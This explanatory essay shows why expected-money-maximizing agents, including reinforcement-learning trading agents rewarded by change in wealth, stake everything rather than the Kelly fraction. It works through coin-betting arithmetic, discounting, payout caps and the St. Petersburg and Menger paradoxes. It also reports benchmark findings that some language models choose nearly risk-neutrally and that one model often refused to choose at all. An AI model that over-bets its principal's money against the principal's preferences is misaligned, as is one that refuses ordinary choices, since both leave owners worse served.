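# Why agents paid in proportion to returns bet more than the Kelly criterion allows

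## What happens when an agent is paid a fixed share of the returns?

The Kelly criterion is a rule for choosing how much money to put on a favourable bet that comes up repeatedly. John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, published it in the 1950s, and gamblers and investors adopted it. The rule gives the stake at which money grows fastest over a long series of bets, which is usually much less than everything the bettor has.

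When one party chooses the bets and another owns the money, economists call the owner the principal and the party who acts on the owner's behalf the agent. A fund manager is an agent for an investor, and a trading program is an agent for the company that trained it. The principal–agent problem is the conflict that arises when the interests of the two differ. The usual examples involve an agent who slacks off or hides information, but an honest and competent agent can also bet far more than its principal would like, even if it bears its part of every loss as well as every gain. Linear pay, meaning a fixed share of the returns, is enough to cause this if the agent ranks its options by the average amount of money they bring.

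### A coin that favours the bettor

A coin-betting game shows the mismatch. In *Rational Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, Haghani and Dewey (2016) gave 61 people, most of them economics and finance students or young finance professionals, $25 each and half an hour to bet on a simulated coin. The players knew that the coin came up heads with probability 0.6, and they could bet any part of their balance on each flip. Bets paid even money, so a winning $1 bet earned $1 of profit. The experimenters capped the payout at $250. The version used from here on has the same coin but no cap, and the bettor starts with wealth of 1 and always bets on heads.

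The expected value of a gamble is the average of its outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The expected profit per unit staked on this coin, called the edge, is 0.6 × 1 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.2. The stake, f, is the fraction of current wealth that the bettor risks in one round. A win multiplies wealth by 1 + f and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f, so gains and losses compound, and the gamble is called multiplicative. With a stake of 20%, a win followed by a loss leaves 1.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 of the starting wealth, because the loss takes a fifth of a larger sum.

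Here are all the possible results of staking 20% or 100% for one round and for two rounds. The median is the outcome with at least half the probability at or above it and at least half at or below it.

| Rounds | Stake | Final wealth (probability) | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 1.2 (0.6); 0.8 (0.4) | 1.04 | 1.2 |
| 1 | 100% | 2 (0.6); 0 (0.4) | 1.2 | 2 |
| 2 | 20% | 1.44 (0.36); 0.96 (0.48); 0.64 (0.16) | 1.0816 | 0.96 |
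| 2 | 100% | 4 (0.36); 0 (0.64) | 1.44 | 0 |

After one round, staking everything looks better on both measures. After two rounds, it looks better only on the mean. The all-in bettor's mean has risen to 1.44, but all of it comes from the 36% chance of winning both rounds. In the other 64% of cases, the bettor has nothing.

The cautious bettor's median of 0.96 is also low, but only because the betting stops so early. Over ten rounds the median bettor wins six times and ends with about 1.22. Over 300 flips, starting from $25 and staking 20% each time, Haghani and Dewey put the median at about $10,500 and the mean at about $3.2 million. So even at a moderate stake, a few very lucky runs account for most of the mean, and raising the stake widens the gap between the mean and the median.

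Other favourable coins behave in the same way. *Ergodicity in reinforcement learning* (Baumann, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) uses a fair coin that adds 50% to the stake on heads and removes 40% on tails. A player who stakes everything each round gains 5% a round on average. Yet after two rounds the player is ahead only if both tosses were heads, which has a one in four chance.

### Two ways of valuing the same money

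The better stake depends on how much the person judging it values different amounts of money. Economists describe this with a utility function, which assigns a value to each level of wealth, and assume that people choose the gamble with the highest expected utility.

If an agent's utility is linear in money, each extra dollar is worth as much to it as the last, so it is risk-neutral and considers only expected money. If its utility is concave, each extra dollar adds less than the last, and the agent is risk-averse. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), which proposes training AI systems to value resources in this risk-averse way, gives the example of an AI that takes a sure $40 over an even chance of $100 or nothing. A risk-neutral AI would take the gamble because it is worth $50 on average.

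Log utility is the logarithm of wealth, which is a concave function. Every doubling of wealth adds the same utility, whether from $1,000 to $2,000 or from $1 million to $2 million. Halving wealth lowers utility by as much as doubling raises it, and losing everything is infinitely bad because the logarithm falls without limit as wealth approaches zero.

For a principal with log utility, staking 20% of wealth on this coin changes the expected natural logarithm of wealth by 0.6 × ln 1.2 + 0.4 × ln 0.8, or about 0.020 per round, which is worth as much as a sure gain of about 2%. This is the Kelly stake for the coin, and no other stake gives higher expected log utility. Staking 100% gives an expected utility of minus infinity, however large the prize for winning, because there is a 40% chance of ending with nothing. A risk-neutral agent prefers to stake everything, because that multiplies expected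 wealth by 1.2, while a 20% stake multiplies it by only 1.04. Denain and Steinhardt's lecture notes, *Kelly Betting*, make the same point with a fair coin that pays back three times the amount bet. Someone who wants the most dollars in expectation should bet all of them, and will lose all of them half the time.

Risk neutrality is often an unrealistic assumption about people, but it is becoming a fair approximation for AI systems, at least in simple tests. In *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors*, Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues (2026) offered language models a choice between a sure payment and an even chance of 20 tokens or nothing. They varied the sure payment to find the amount at which each model was indifferent, with a lower amount meaning more caution. For OpenAI's full-size models, this amount rose from 7.57 tokens with GPT-4.1 to 9.29 with GPT-5.1 and 9.49 with GPT-5.6, which the researchers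 count as full risk neutrality although the gamble's mean is 10.

Across a wider set of tests, most of the leading 2026 models chose by expected value, and what the payoffs were made little difference. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was more risk-averse, and Opus 5.5 was even more so, often to the point of refusing to choose. However, the tests used one-off choices, and none involved managing a balance that compounds. Mikaelson and colleagues also warn that answers about lotteries may not predict what a model does when it acts on its own.

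### When the reward is money

Reinforcement learning can build the same preference into a system directly. In this kind of training the system takes actions, receives a number called a reward after each one, and adjusts its policy, the rule by which it picks actions, so as to collect more. The standard objective is the expected sum of rewards:

maximize E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T]

Here r₁ is the reward after the first round, T is the number of rounds, and E is the expected value. The field's "reward hypothesis", due to the computer scientist Richard Sutton, holds that any goal can be written in this form. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) works out the conditions under which the hypothesis is true. It also distinguishes between two cases: the goal may belong to the learning agent or, as is common in practice, to a designer who wants the agent to pursue it.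 In the second case, the designer is the principal and the reward is the agent's pay.

Suppose the designer makes the reward equal to the change in money, so that the reward in round t is W_t − W_{t−1}, where W_t is wealth after that round. The sum over all rounds is then

(W₁ − W₀) + (W₂ − W₁) + … + (W_T − W_{T−1}) = W_T − W₀

When the rewards are added up, every intermediate wealth figure appears once with a plus and once with a minus, leaving only final wealth minus starting wealth. For example, a bettor who starts with 1, stakes 20% each time, wins and then loses collects rewards of +0.2 and −0.24. They add up to −0.04, the change from 1 to 0.96. Since starting wealth is the same whatever the agent does, maximizing the expected sum of rewards means maximizing expected final wealth, even though the bets compound. *Reinforcement learning with non-ergodic reward increments* (Baumann, Noorani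 and colleagues, 2023) proves that a stake of 100% gives the highest expected sum for the 50/40 coin.

Designers often add a discount factor, a number slightly below 1 that shrinks later rewards. The terms then no longer cancel exactly, but larger stakes still give a higher expected total reward. With a factor of 0.9, the expected total over two rounds of the 60/40 coin is 0.077 at a stake of 20% and 0.416 at 100%.

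Trading researchers routinely use this reward. *FinRL Contests* (Wang, Holzer and colleagues, 2025) describes three public competitions for trading agents, held from 2023 to 2025. Four of the five tasks rewarded the change in portfolio value, and one of those four also penalized high risk. None of the five rewarded the logarithm of the return. In the paper's worked example, an agent holds ten shares at $200 and buys five more, and the price then rises to $201. The agent's cash falls by $1,000 and the value of its shares rises by $1,015, so the reward is 15.

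*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Automated Stock Trading* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) also rewards the agent for the change in portfolio value, less trading costs. To handle crashes, it adds a rule that makes the agent stop buying and sell everything it holds when an index of market turbulence passes a threshold. In ordinary markets, the reward still counts a dollar gained and a dollar lost equally. This is the objective designers set, but the trained agents may bet more or less boldly than it implies, because training only approximates it.

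### Why a smaller share doesn't help

A principal who worries about reckless betting might try cutting the agent's share. For an expected-money maximizer this does nothing.

An agent who receives a share s of any profit and pays the same share of any loss has expected pay of s × (E[W_T] − W₀). With a 20% share over two rounds of the coin, the agent earns 0.016 on average by staking a fifth of wealth each time and 0.088 by staking everything. With a 1% share, the figures are 0.0008 and 0.0044, so going all in still pays more than five times as much. The ranking of stakes is the same for any positive share, because s multiplies the expected profit of every option equally. Adding a flat salary wouldn't change the ranking either, because it would raise the pay from every option by the same amount.

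The same fact is well known in reinforcement learning, where scaling all rewards by a positive constant does not change the optimal policy. *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?* (2019) derives this in one line from the linearity of expectation. Bowling and colleagues derive it from preferences, which determine the reward function only up to a positive scale factor.

An expected-money maximizer would place the same bets with a 1% share of the returns as with a 20% share, so an observer can't infer the size of the share from the bets alone. Skalse and Abate (2024) study how to infer an agent's reward from its behaviour in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, and note that different rewards can produce exactly the same optimal policy.

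If the agent is risk-averse, the size of the share matters, and a smaller share can lead to a larger bet. Suppose a fund manager with log utility has personal savings of 1 and runs a fund that also holds 1, for a single flip of the coin. On a half share, staking the whole fund would leave the manager with 1.5 or 0.5. That lowers expected log wealth by 0.034, whereas a 20% stake raises it by 0.015, so the manager prefers the 20% stake. On a tenth share, staking the whole fund would leave the manager with 1.1 or 0.9. That raises expected log wealth by 0.015, compared with 0.004 for the 20% stake, so the manager now prefers to stake the whole fund, because losing it would reduce the manager's own wealth by only 0.1.

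(An agent that shares losses also takes some risk off the principal. The correction is small: with a 10% share, settled every round, a log-utility principal would want a stake of about 22% instead of 20%. Rewards in training cost the principal nothing, so for an AI agent there is no correction to make.)

### Over-betting by whose standard?

An agent over-bets when it stakes more than the principal would prefer. It can do so without making a mistake. The all-in agent knows the odds and correctly calculates which stake best serves its own preferences, so better forecasts or more computing power wouldn't make it bet less.

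Haghani and Dewey use the word differently, for poor play by people betting on their own account. Eighteen of their 61 players bet their whole balance on one flip. Because payouts were capped at $250, this was a bad idea even for a player who cared only about expected money and had guessed roughly where the cap lay. Staking a steady 10% to 20% of the balance reached the cap about 95% of the time, for an expected payout just under $240. Betting everything on heads even once meant a 40% chance of leaving with nothing, so the expected payout could not exceed $150. Those players bet badly by almost any standard, and teaching them about bet sizing might well have helped, whereas it would achieve nothing with the all-in agent in the uncapped game.

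An agent can also bet too little. Mikaelson and colleagues count an AI as misaligned with its user if it is either too cautious or too bold, and the right amount of caution depends on the user's circumstances as well as the shape of the user's utility function. Haghani and Dewey point out that log utility is more tolerant of risk than most people are, but also that their players had more money than the $25 in the game. A log-utility principal with 100 in the bank and 1 in the game would want the agent to bet the whole 1 on a single flip, so an agent that staked only 20% of it would be under-betting.

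## Why does maximizing expected money mean staking everything?

Over two flips of the 60/40 coin, staking everything gave a mean of 1.44, against 1.08 for a stake of 20%. Staking everything has the highest mean over any fixed number of flips, and no plan that varies the stake, such as betting boldly at first and then protecting the winnings, does better. The proof is short and shows which features of the game the result depends on.

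### The same stake every round

Suppose the agent stakes the same fraction f of its wealth every round. Let X be the profit per unit staked, +1 for a win and −1 for a loss, so that its expected value is the edge, e = 0.2. Each round multiplies wealth by 1 + fX. Because the flips are independent, the expected value of all these multipliers together is the product of their separate expected values, so after T rounds

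E[W_T] = W₀(1 + fe)^T

Each bet multiplies expected wealth by 1 + fe, where f is the fraction of wealth staked and e is the edge. If the edge is positive, raising f always raises this factor, so expected wealth is highest at f = 1, when the agent stakes everything. Baumann and colleagues used the same formula in their 2023 proof for the 50/40 coin, which gains 50% or loses 40% of the stake and so has an edge of 0.05.

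An agent that starts with 1 and stakes everything on each of 20 flips of the 60/40 coin has a mean final wealth of 1.2²⁰, or about 38.3. It ends with 1,048,576 if it wins every flip, which has a chance of about one in 27,000, and with nothing otherwise. An agent that stakes 20% of its wealth on each flip has a mean of only 2.19, but its median is about 1.50 and it finishes ahead 60% of the time.

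### Working backwards from the last round

The formula compares only fixed stakes, but an agent could also change its stake depending on its wealth, its luck so far or the number of rounds left. Backward induction covers all such plans by starting with the last round and working backwards.

In the last round, an agent with wealth w that stakes a fraction f ends with w(1 + fe) on average. This is largest when f = 1, so the agent stakes everything and expects to finish with 1.2w. One round earlier, the agent again stakes everything, because the last round will multiply its wealth by 1.2 on average, whatever that wealth is, so it maximizes expected final money by maximizing its average wealth after the current flip. With two rounds left, it therefore expects to finish with 1.44w.

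The same step works at any distance from the end. Write V_n(w) for the highest expected final wealth that an agent with wealth w can reach with n rounds left. With no rounds left, V₀(w) = w. If V_n(w) = (1 + e)ⁿw, then with one more round to play

V_{n+1}(w) = max over f of E[V_n(w(1 + fX))] = max over f of (1 + e)ⁿw(1 + fe) = (1 + e)ⁿ⁺¹w

and the maximum is at f = 1. The value of wealth is therefore always a constant times w, and a full stake is best in every round and at every level of wealth. (The argument needs a last round to start from, so it covers any finite number of rounds but leaves out games with no end.)

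An agent that has won 19 flips in a row holds 524,288. Staking it all on the twentieth flip raises its expected wealth to about 629,000, so an agent that maximizes expected money makes the bet, despite a 40% chance of losing everything.

Such an agent stakes everything on a favorable bet even when it takes all later bets into account. Losing a dollar reduces what it can bet later by exactly as much as winning a dollar increases it. Suppose today's coin wins 51% of the time and tomorrow's wins 90%. A dollar held back for tomorrow is worth 1.80 on average, while a dollar staked today and then again tomorrow is worth 1.02 × 1.80, or about 1.84. So the agent stakes everything today, although this gives it a 49% chance of having nothing to bet on tomorrow's much better coin.

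Edward Thorp, the mathematician who applied Kelly's formula to casino games and financial markets, reaches the same result by a shorter route. Thorp (2006) lets B_k be the amount of money bet in round k, chosen by any rule at all, and shows that

E[W_T] = W₀ + e × (E[B₁] + E[B₂] + … + E[B_T])

Expected profit is the edge times the expected total amount bet, so an agent maximizes it by betting as much as possible in every round. Over 20 rounds, the all-in agent bets about 187 in total on average, for an expected profit of 37.3. The 20% bettor bets about 6, for an expected profit of 1.2. Thorp calls maximizing expected profit "usually undesirable", since the chance of losing everything approaches certainty as the rounds go on.

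### Any positive edge will do

The size of the edge affects how much money the agent expects to make, but not how much it stakes. In *On Kelly Betting*, Hsieh and Barmish (2017) write the chance of winning an even-money bet as 0.5 + ε. Maximizing expected wealth means staking everything however small ε is, whereas the Kelly stake is a fraction 2ε of wealth.

| Chance of winning | Edge | Stake that maximizes expected money | Kelly stake | Mean after 20 all-in rounds | Chance of having anything left |
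|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.02 | 100% | 2% | 1.49 | 0.00014% |
| 60% | 0.2 | 100% | 20% | 38.3 | 0.0037% |
| 90% | 0.8 | 100% | 80% | 127,482 | 12.2% |

With the 51% coin, the agent accepts the near-certain loss of everything for an average gain of 49% over 20 rounds.

This also makes the agent very sensitive to small errors about the odds. At 50% it doesn't care how much it bets, and below 50% it bets nothing on heads. If it believes a coin lands heads 51% of the time when the true figure is 49%, it stakes everything and loses a third of its money on average over 20 rounds. A Kelly bettor with the same false belief stakes 2% and loses less than 1% on average.

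If the agent can borrow, it stakes the borrowed money too. Suppose the 50/40 coin is an investment, and a lender offers the agent an interest-free loan equal to its own wealth each round. With the loan invested, heads adds 100% to the agent's wealth and tails removes 80%. The average gain doubles from 5% to 10% a round, so the agent borrows all it can. One head and one tail now leave it with 2 × 0.2 = 0.4 of its starting money, compared with 0.9 without the loan.

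Peters and Adamou (2011), in *Leverage efficiency*, derive this for an investor who can adjust a loan continuously. Leverage, l, is the amount invested divided by the investor's own wealth. If safe deposits and loans both carry an interest rate r, and the risky asset returns μ more than that on average, expected wealth grows at the rate r + lμ. When μ is positive, this rate rises with l without limit, so an investor maximizing expected wealth borrows as much as the lender allows. They warn that doing so is likely to ruin the investor.

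The agent also puts all its money on the single best bet. If one coin wins 60% of the time and another wins 59% of the time, both at even odds, it stakes everything on the first, because each dollar moved to the second lowers expected profit by two cents.

### Discounting and long-run averages

Reinforcement learning often uses objectives that differ slightly from expected final money, which raises the question of whether any of them would make the agent more careful. The most common change is discounting, which multiplies a reward that arrives k rounds from now by γᵏ, where γ is the discount factor.

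Let the reward again be the change in money each round, and suppose that with n rounds left the best expected discounted total is c_n w, for some constant c_n. This is true with no rounds left, where c₀ = 0. With one more round to play, the agent chooses f to maximize

few + γc_n w(1 + fe)

The first term is the expected reward from this round, and the second is the discounted value of later rounds. As f rises, the first term increases and the second never decreases, so the best stake is again f = 1. The new constant is c_{n+1} = e + γ(1 + e)c_n.

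The stake is the same for every discount factor γ from 0, where the agent considers only the next reward, to 1, where it doesn't discount. To make the agent cautious, the objective would have to give the millionth dollar less weight than the first, and discounting doesn't do that.

The writer Gwern suggests in *The Kelly Coin-Flipping Game*, an analysis of Haghani and Dewey's experiment, that a discount factor can also be understood as a chance that the game stops. If each round has a 1% chance of being the last and the agent keeps what it has when play ends, a dollar is still worth the same to the agent at every level of wealth, so it still stakes everything. Baumann and colleagues (2026) list the connection between discounting and the gap between averages over many runs and averages over time as an open question for reinforcement learning. In this game, however, the recursion above is enough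 to determine how much an agent that maximizes expected discounted reward will stake.

Average-reward reinforcement learning seems more promising. Its objective is the reward per round over a very long run, which sounds like what a long-term investor should want. However, as Baumann and colleagues point out, the method still takes an expected value before it averages over time. For any fixed number of rounds, the average is just the expected total divided by that number, so the ranking of stakes stays the same. Over 20 rounds of the 60/40 coin, the expected reward per round is 1.87 at full stake and 0.06 at a stake of 20%. (As the number of rounds grows without limit, the expected average becomes infinite for every positive stake, and the objective can no longer tell them apart.)

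Averaging along a single run first gives a different answer. The all-in agent eventually loses its starting wealth of 1 and then earns nothing, so its average reward per round shrinks to zero. An agent that stakes 20% grows richer without limit in almost every run.

Maximizing average reward helps with some other risks. Baumann and colleagues describe a delivery robot that earns 100 points per delivery and loses a point per time step. It can take a safe route of 20 steps or a direct route of 10 steps, on which someone destroys it on 1% of trips. The direct route yields about 89 points per trip while the robot lasts, compared with 80 for the safe one. But a robot that always takes the direct route survives for only about 100 trips on average, so it collects about 8,900 points in its lifetime. Averaged over an endless future, that is zero per trip, so the safe route has the higher average reward.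 The coin is different because the winnings compound. Each round, the chance that the all-in agent still has money is multiplied by 0.6, but the amount it has if it survives doubles, so its expected wealth keeps growing.

### A cap on winnings

The proof assumes that an extra dollar is worth the same to the agent whether it is rich or poor. A limit on the payout breaks this assumption. In Haghani and Dewey's game, which pays at most $250, a player with $240 and one flip left can gain at most $10. Betting $10 gives an expected payout of $242, while betting everything gives $150, so even a player who cares only about expected money bets $10.

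Gwern and several collaborators solved the game by backward induction, for every balance in cents and up to 300 flips. Perfect play from $25 pays $246.61 on average. In simulations, a player who staked 20% of the balance on each flip until reaching $250, then stopped betting, averaged $236.20.

The table gives the best first bets for a player with $25, calculated from an exact formula that Arthur Breitman contributed. The formula allows bets of any size.

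| Flips left | Best first bet | Mean payout with perfect play | Mean payout staking 20% (simulated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $25 | $30.00 | $26.00 |
| 3 | $25 | $43.20 | $28.20 |
| 6 | $17.19 to $21.88 | $53.65 | $31.50 |
| 23 | $8.28 to $10.79 | $93.85 | $58.70 |
| 300 | about $0.40 to $4.37 | $246.61 | $236.20 |

With three flips left, the cap makes no difference, because three straight wins would bring the player only to $200. With 23 flips left, the best first bet is well below $25 but still about twice the Kelly bet of $5. The player bets less than the Kelly amount only when so many flips remain that it can expect to reach $250 with small bets. Getting there sooner is then worth very little, and the main remaining risk is going broke.

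A range of bets is often tied for best because of the shape of the value function, which gives the player's expected payout at each balance. Its graph is made of straight segments, each two-thirds as steep as the one before. When a win would put the player one segment higher than a loss would, each dollar lost lowers the expected payout 1.5 times as much as each dollar won raises it. The coin wins 1.5 times as often as it loses, so the two effects cancel, and betting a little more or less doesn't change the expected payout.

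With 300 flips left, a first bet of $2 is therefore one of many equally good choices. Kelly's $5 is just outside the range of these bets, and it costs only about three cents if the player bets perfectly from then on. The rest of the $10 gap comes from later flips, where the 20% rule keeps raising the bet as the balance nears the cap. With $125 in hand and 200 flips to go, the best bets are no larger than about $14, but a player following the rule bets $25. Gwern found that the best fixed stake for the 300-flip game was about 12% of the balance.

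So an agent that maximizes expected money can look prudent. Someone who watched it play the capped game for 300 flips would see small, steady bets and might conclude that it was risk-averse. But if the experimenters then removed the cap, it would bet its whole balance on the next flip.

### Minimum bets and worsening odds

A minimum bet makes no difference to the all-in agent in the uncapped game, because the agent bets more than the minimum until it goes broke, but it can matter a lot to a cautious bettor. A log-utility principal with $25 that had to bet at least $10 on the 60/40 coin would rather not play, since risking 40% of its wealth slightly lowers its expected log wealth. In the capped game, a minimum also leaves a small risk of ruin that more flips can't remove. When Gwern and collaborators set the minimum at $1, the expected payout levelled off just below $250 after about 2,150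 flips. With one-cent bets, it reached $250, to within the computer's precision, after 1,932 flips.

Odds that worsen for large bets are a more serious limit. *Against the Odds*, a textbook chapter on gambling, describes a bookmaker who offers 3.5 to 1, sees many people take the bet and cuts the odds to 3 to 1. Suppose a bookmaker starts at even money on the 60/40 coin and lowers the odds as the bet grows, so that a winning bet of s dollars earns a profit of 1 − s/1000 per dollar. The expected profit is then 0.2s − 0.0006s², which peaks at a bet of about $167. On the last flip, an expected-money maximizer with $100 would still bet everything, but one with $1,000 would bet about a sixth of it.

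Large investors face something similar in financial markets. Peters and Adamou argue that when many investors borrow to buy the same risky assets, they push up the price of those assets and the interest rate on safe ones, and both shrink the edge. An agent whose trades are too small to move prices would still stake everything.

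## What does the St. Petersburg game show about valuing money linearly?

The all-in bettor's mean is finite for any fixed number of rounds, but the St. Petersburg game, a much older gamble, has no fixed length and an infinite mean. Someone flips a fair coin until it comes up heads. The player receives 1 ducat if that happens on the first flip, and the prize doubles with each additional flip.

The first head comes on flip n with probability 1/2ⁿ, and the prize is then 2ⁿ⁻¹ ducats. Every possible length of game therefore adds half a ducat to the mean:

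½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 + ⅛ × 4 + … = ½ + ½ + ½ + …

The sum grows without limit. Yet half of all plays pay the minimum of 1 ducat, and three-quarters pay 2 or less.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, the mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli posed the problem in a letter of 1713, using a die, and Gabriel Cramer replaced the die with a coin in 1728. Nicolaus thought that any reasonable man would gladly sell his place in the game for 20 ducats. Whoever bought it at that price would lose money in 31 plays out of 32. An expected-money maximizer would buy it anyway, and would pay 20 million just as readily. (With enough plays, as Samuelson notes in *Risk and Uncertainty*, the player will very probably end up ahead at any fixed price, but one play offers no such comfort.)

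The philosopher James Joyce pointed out that a gamble with infinite value is worth more to the player than any prize it can pay. A player who values money linearly would therefore hand back winnings of 1,024 ducats, or even a million, for another play.

### Bernoulli's logarithm

Nicolaus's cousin Daniel Bernoulli published the best-known answer in 1738 in the journal of the St. Petersburg academy, which is how the game got its name. His *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk* (translated 1954) starts with a poor man who holds a lottery ticket that is equally likely to pay 20,000 ducats or nothing. The ticket is worth 10,000 ducats on average, but Bernoulli thinks the man would be wise to sell it for 9,000, and that a rich man would be wise to buy it at that price. If so, the value of a gamble depends on who holds it, and the average prize can't be the right measure for everyone.

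Bernoulli proposed that a small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to the wealth a person already has, so one ducat means as much to someone with 100 ducats as ten ducats mean to someone with 1,000. Adding up the utility of many small gains gives the logarithm of wealth. With log utility, the ticket holder should sell for 9,000 ducats if the rest of his wealth is below 40,500, and a buyer should pay that price only if his wealth is above 49,500.

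Bernoulli counted earning power as part of wealth, so even a beggar has some wealth, and only someone starving to death has none. That makes it easier to accept that losing everything is infinitely bad. He wrote that a man who risks his entire fortune "acts like a simpleton", however much he might win.

In the St. Petersburg game, the logarithm makes the sum finite because each doubling of a large prize adds only about ln 2 to the player's utility, while the chance of getting it halves. Suppose a player with 100 ducats gets to play for free. The player's expected log wealth is

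½ ln 101 + ¼ ln 102 + ⅛ ln 104 + … ≈ 4.648 ≈ ln 104.39

so the player would accept a sure 4.39 ducats instead. Bernoulli gave rounded figures for the first four levels of wealth below.

| Starting wealth (ducats) | Sure sum worth as much as a free play (ducats) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 |
| 10 | 3.04 |
| 100 | 4.39 |
| 1,000 | 5.97 |
| 1,000,000 | 10.94 |

For a rich player, doubling the starting wealth raises the sure sum by only about half a ducat. The game would be worth Nicolaus's 20 ducats to someone with a fortune of about 290 billion ducats.

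### An agent that can choose when to stop

The mean payoff from repeated all-in betting also comes from ever larger and rarer wins. If the number of rounds is fixed, the agent has to stop eventually. Suppose instead that it can stake everything on the 60/40 coin as many times as it likes and leave with its winnings after any flip.

An agent that starts with 1 and plans to stop after N wins has a 0.6ᴺ chance of leaving with 2ᴺ, so its expected payout is 1.2ᴺ. After every win, one more bet has a higher expected value than leaving, so an agent that compares the two by expected money never chooses to stop. But the chance of winning N flips in a row approaches zero as N grows, so the agent loses everything with probability one, after two and a half flips on average.

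The online discussion *Triple or nothing paradox* describes the same problem with a fair coin that triples the player's money. One participant points out that the step-by-step reasoning is flawed because the agent values each bet as if it would stop afterwards, but then keeps betting. Judging whole plans avoids this mistake, but there is no best plan, because stopping after eleven wins is better on average than stopping after ten, stopping after twelve is better still, and so on. Never stopping is worth nothing, so even refusing to play is better. *Satan, Saint Peter and Saint Petersburg* (2014) uses the term "discontinuity at infinity" for cases like this, in which each choice in a series is better than the last, but the limit of the series is far worse.

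Another participant offers a version without gambling. A box holds one unit of utility and gains another every hour until its owner opens it. Opening it an hour later is always better, but an owner who waits forever gets nothing. An owner who could commit to opening the box after, say, fifty years would still do very well.

In *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2004) defend standard decision theory by appealing to the possibility of commitment. If a decision rule leads to disaster only when the agent can't bind itself to a plan, they don't count that against the rule. In *Binding and Its Consequences*, Meacham (2010) argues that this defence has surprising implications elsewhere in decision theory and suggests rejecting the defence.

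The dispute matters less for the all-in bettor than for the owner of the box, because most of the bettor's trouble comes from how it values money. Without a commitment to stop, it is certain to lose everything. If it binds itself to stop after 100 wins, its mean payoff is about 83 million, but its chance of leaving with anything is still less than one in 10²².

The agent can turn its bets into a St. Petersburg game by rolling a die after every win and stopping when it rolls a six. It leaves with 2 with probability 0.1, with 4 with probability 0.05, with 8 with probability 0.025 and so on. Each prize adds 0.2 to the mean, so the mean is infinite, which is higher than the mean of any plan to stop after a fixed number of wins. The agent still leaves with nothing four times out of five. A twenty-sided die would also give an infinite mean, so expected money gives the agent no way to choose between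 the two dice.

A slightly risk-averse agent also bets until it is broke. If its utility is wealth raised to the power 0.9, another all-in bet multiplies its expected utility by 0.6 × 2⁰·⁹, or about 1.12. A log-utility agent refuses the first all-in bet. If it can stake 20% of its wealth instead, it also has no best time to stop, but continuing makes it richer in almost every run.

### Menger's larger prizes

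Log utility gives the St. Petersburg game a modest value, but in 1934 the mathematician Karl Menger showed that a game with larger prizes can have infinite expected utility even with log utility. An older edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry gives an example in which the prize is $100 for heads on the first flip, $10,000 on the second, $100 million on the third and $10¹⁶ on the fourth, with the number of zeros doubling each time. If utility is the base-10 logarithm of the prize, these prizes are worth 2, 4, 8 and 16 units, and their probabilities are 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. Each possible prize therefore adds one unit to the expected utility, and the total is infinite.

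The same construction works for any utility function with no upper limit. If a player's utility is the square root of the prize, prizes of 4, 16, 64 and so on make the game's expected utility infinite. Philosophers now usually state the prizes directly in units of utility.

The physicist Ole Peters argues in *Menger 1934 revisited* (2011) that Menger mistakenly added up the utility of the prizes and left out the cost of the ticket. By Peters's reasoning, a log-utility player with $1,000 would pay any price below $1,100 for the game with the $100 minimum, but not $1,100 itself, because that would mean an even chance of ending up with nothing. So the economist Kenneth Arrow was wrong to summarize Menger's result by saying that the player would pay any finite sum.

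Varma (2013), in *Time Resolution of the St. Petersburg Paradox*, replies that Menger was asking a different question, namely how much money the player would need in order to give up a free play. This amount is larger than the price the player would pay for a ticket, because paying leaves the player poorer. In the original game, someone with 10 ducats would give up a free play for 3.04 ducats but would pay at most about 2.88 for a ticket. In Menger's game, there is a limit to what a log-utility player would pay, but no sure sum is large enough to make that player give up a free play.

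Varma is right that Menger's result survives. Peters's limit on the price is also not very reassuring, because a player who pays $1,099.99 has an even chance of being left with one cent. Peters says it would be unwise to follow the rule literally in a game that people would be lucky to meet once in their lives.

Menger's game does little to undermine log utility as a rule for choosing stakes. The game requires prizes whose logarithms double with every flip, and no series of bets at fixed odds pays that much. A bettor at even odds can at most double its wealth in a round, which adds ln 2 to its log wealth, so its expected log wealth after any fixed number of rounds is finite.

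### What it costs to make the value finite

If utility has an upper limit, both Menger's game and the original have finite expected utility. Cramer suggested such a limit in 1728, when he supposed that any fortune above 2²⁴ ducats, or about 16.8 million, is worth no more than 2²⁴. The first 24 prizes in the original game then add half a ducat each to its expected value, and all the larger ones together add 1, so the game is worth 13 ducats.

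With Cramer's limit, a player who has 17 million ducats wouldn't give up anything for a chance of more. A player whose utility keeps rising towards an upper limit would give up something. But once wealthy enough, that player would still refuse to risk everything on an even chance of any prize, however large.

Many economists accept this. Arrow wanted utility to be bounded in order to avoid the paradox, and the standard axioms of decision theory support his view. One of them, continuity, requires that if A is worse than B and B is worse than C, some gamble between A and C is as good as B. No gamble can then be worth infinitely much, because even a tiny chance of it would be better than any ordinary prize. The Stanford entry replies that someone offered the St. Petersburg game may have reason to reject the axiom. Arntzenius and colleagues also think that reasonable utility functions may be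 unbounded. They argue that accepting a set of bets that guarantees a loss does not show that an agent is irrational when the set is infinite.

An upper limit on utility gives the all-in bettor a best plan again, but not a cautious one. Suppose the agent's utility is linear up to Cramer's limit and flat above it. If the agent must bet everything or leave, its best plan is to stop at 2²⁴, after 24 straight wins, which it has about a one in 211,000 chance of reaching.

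A finite bank has the same effect on the arithmetic. If the bank can pay at most 2ᵏ ducats, the game's expected value is k/2 + 1 ducats. That is 16 ducats for a bank with 2³⁰ ducats (about 1.07 billion), and only about 21 for a bank with a thousand times as much. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey concluded that anyone who offers the unlimited game is a liar.

The bank's limited funds explain why nobody meets the game in practice, but they don't show that linear utility is reasonable. Against the billion-ducat bank, an expected-money maximizer would pay any price below 16 ducats, although at 15.99 it would lose money 15 times out of 16. The game's value to the agent is also finite only if the agent is certain that the bank is limited. Hájek and Smithson, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, point out that multiplying any positive probability of an unlimited bank by an infinite value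 still gives an infinite value.

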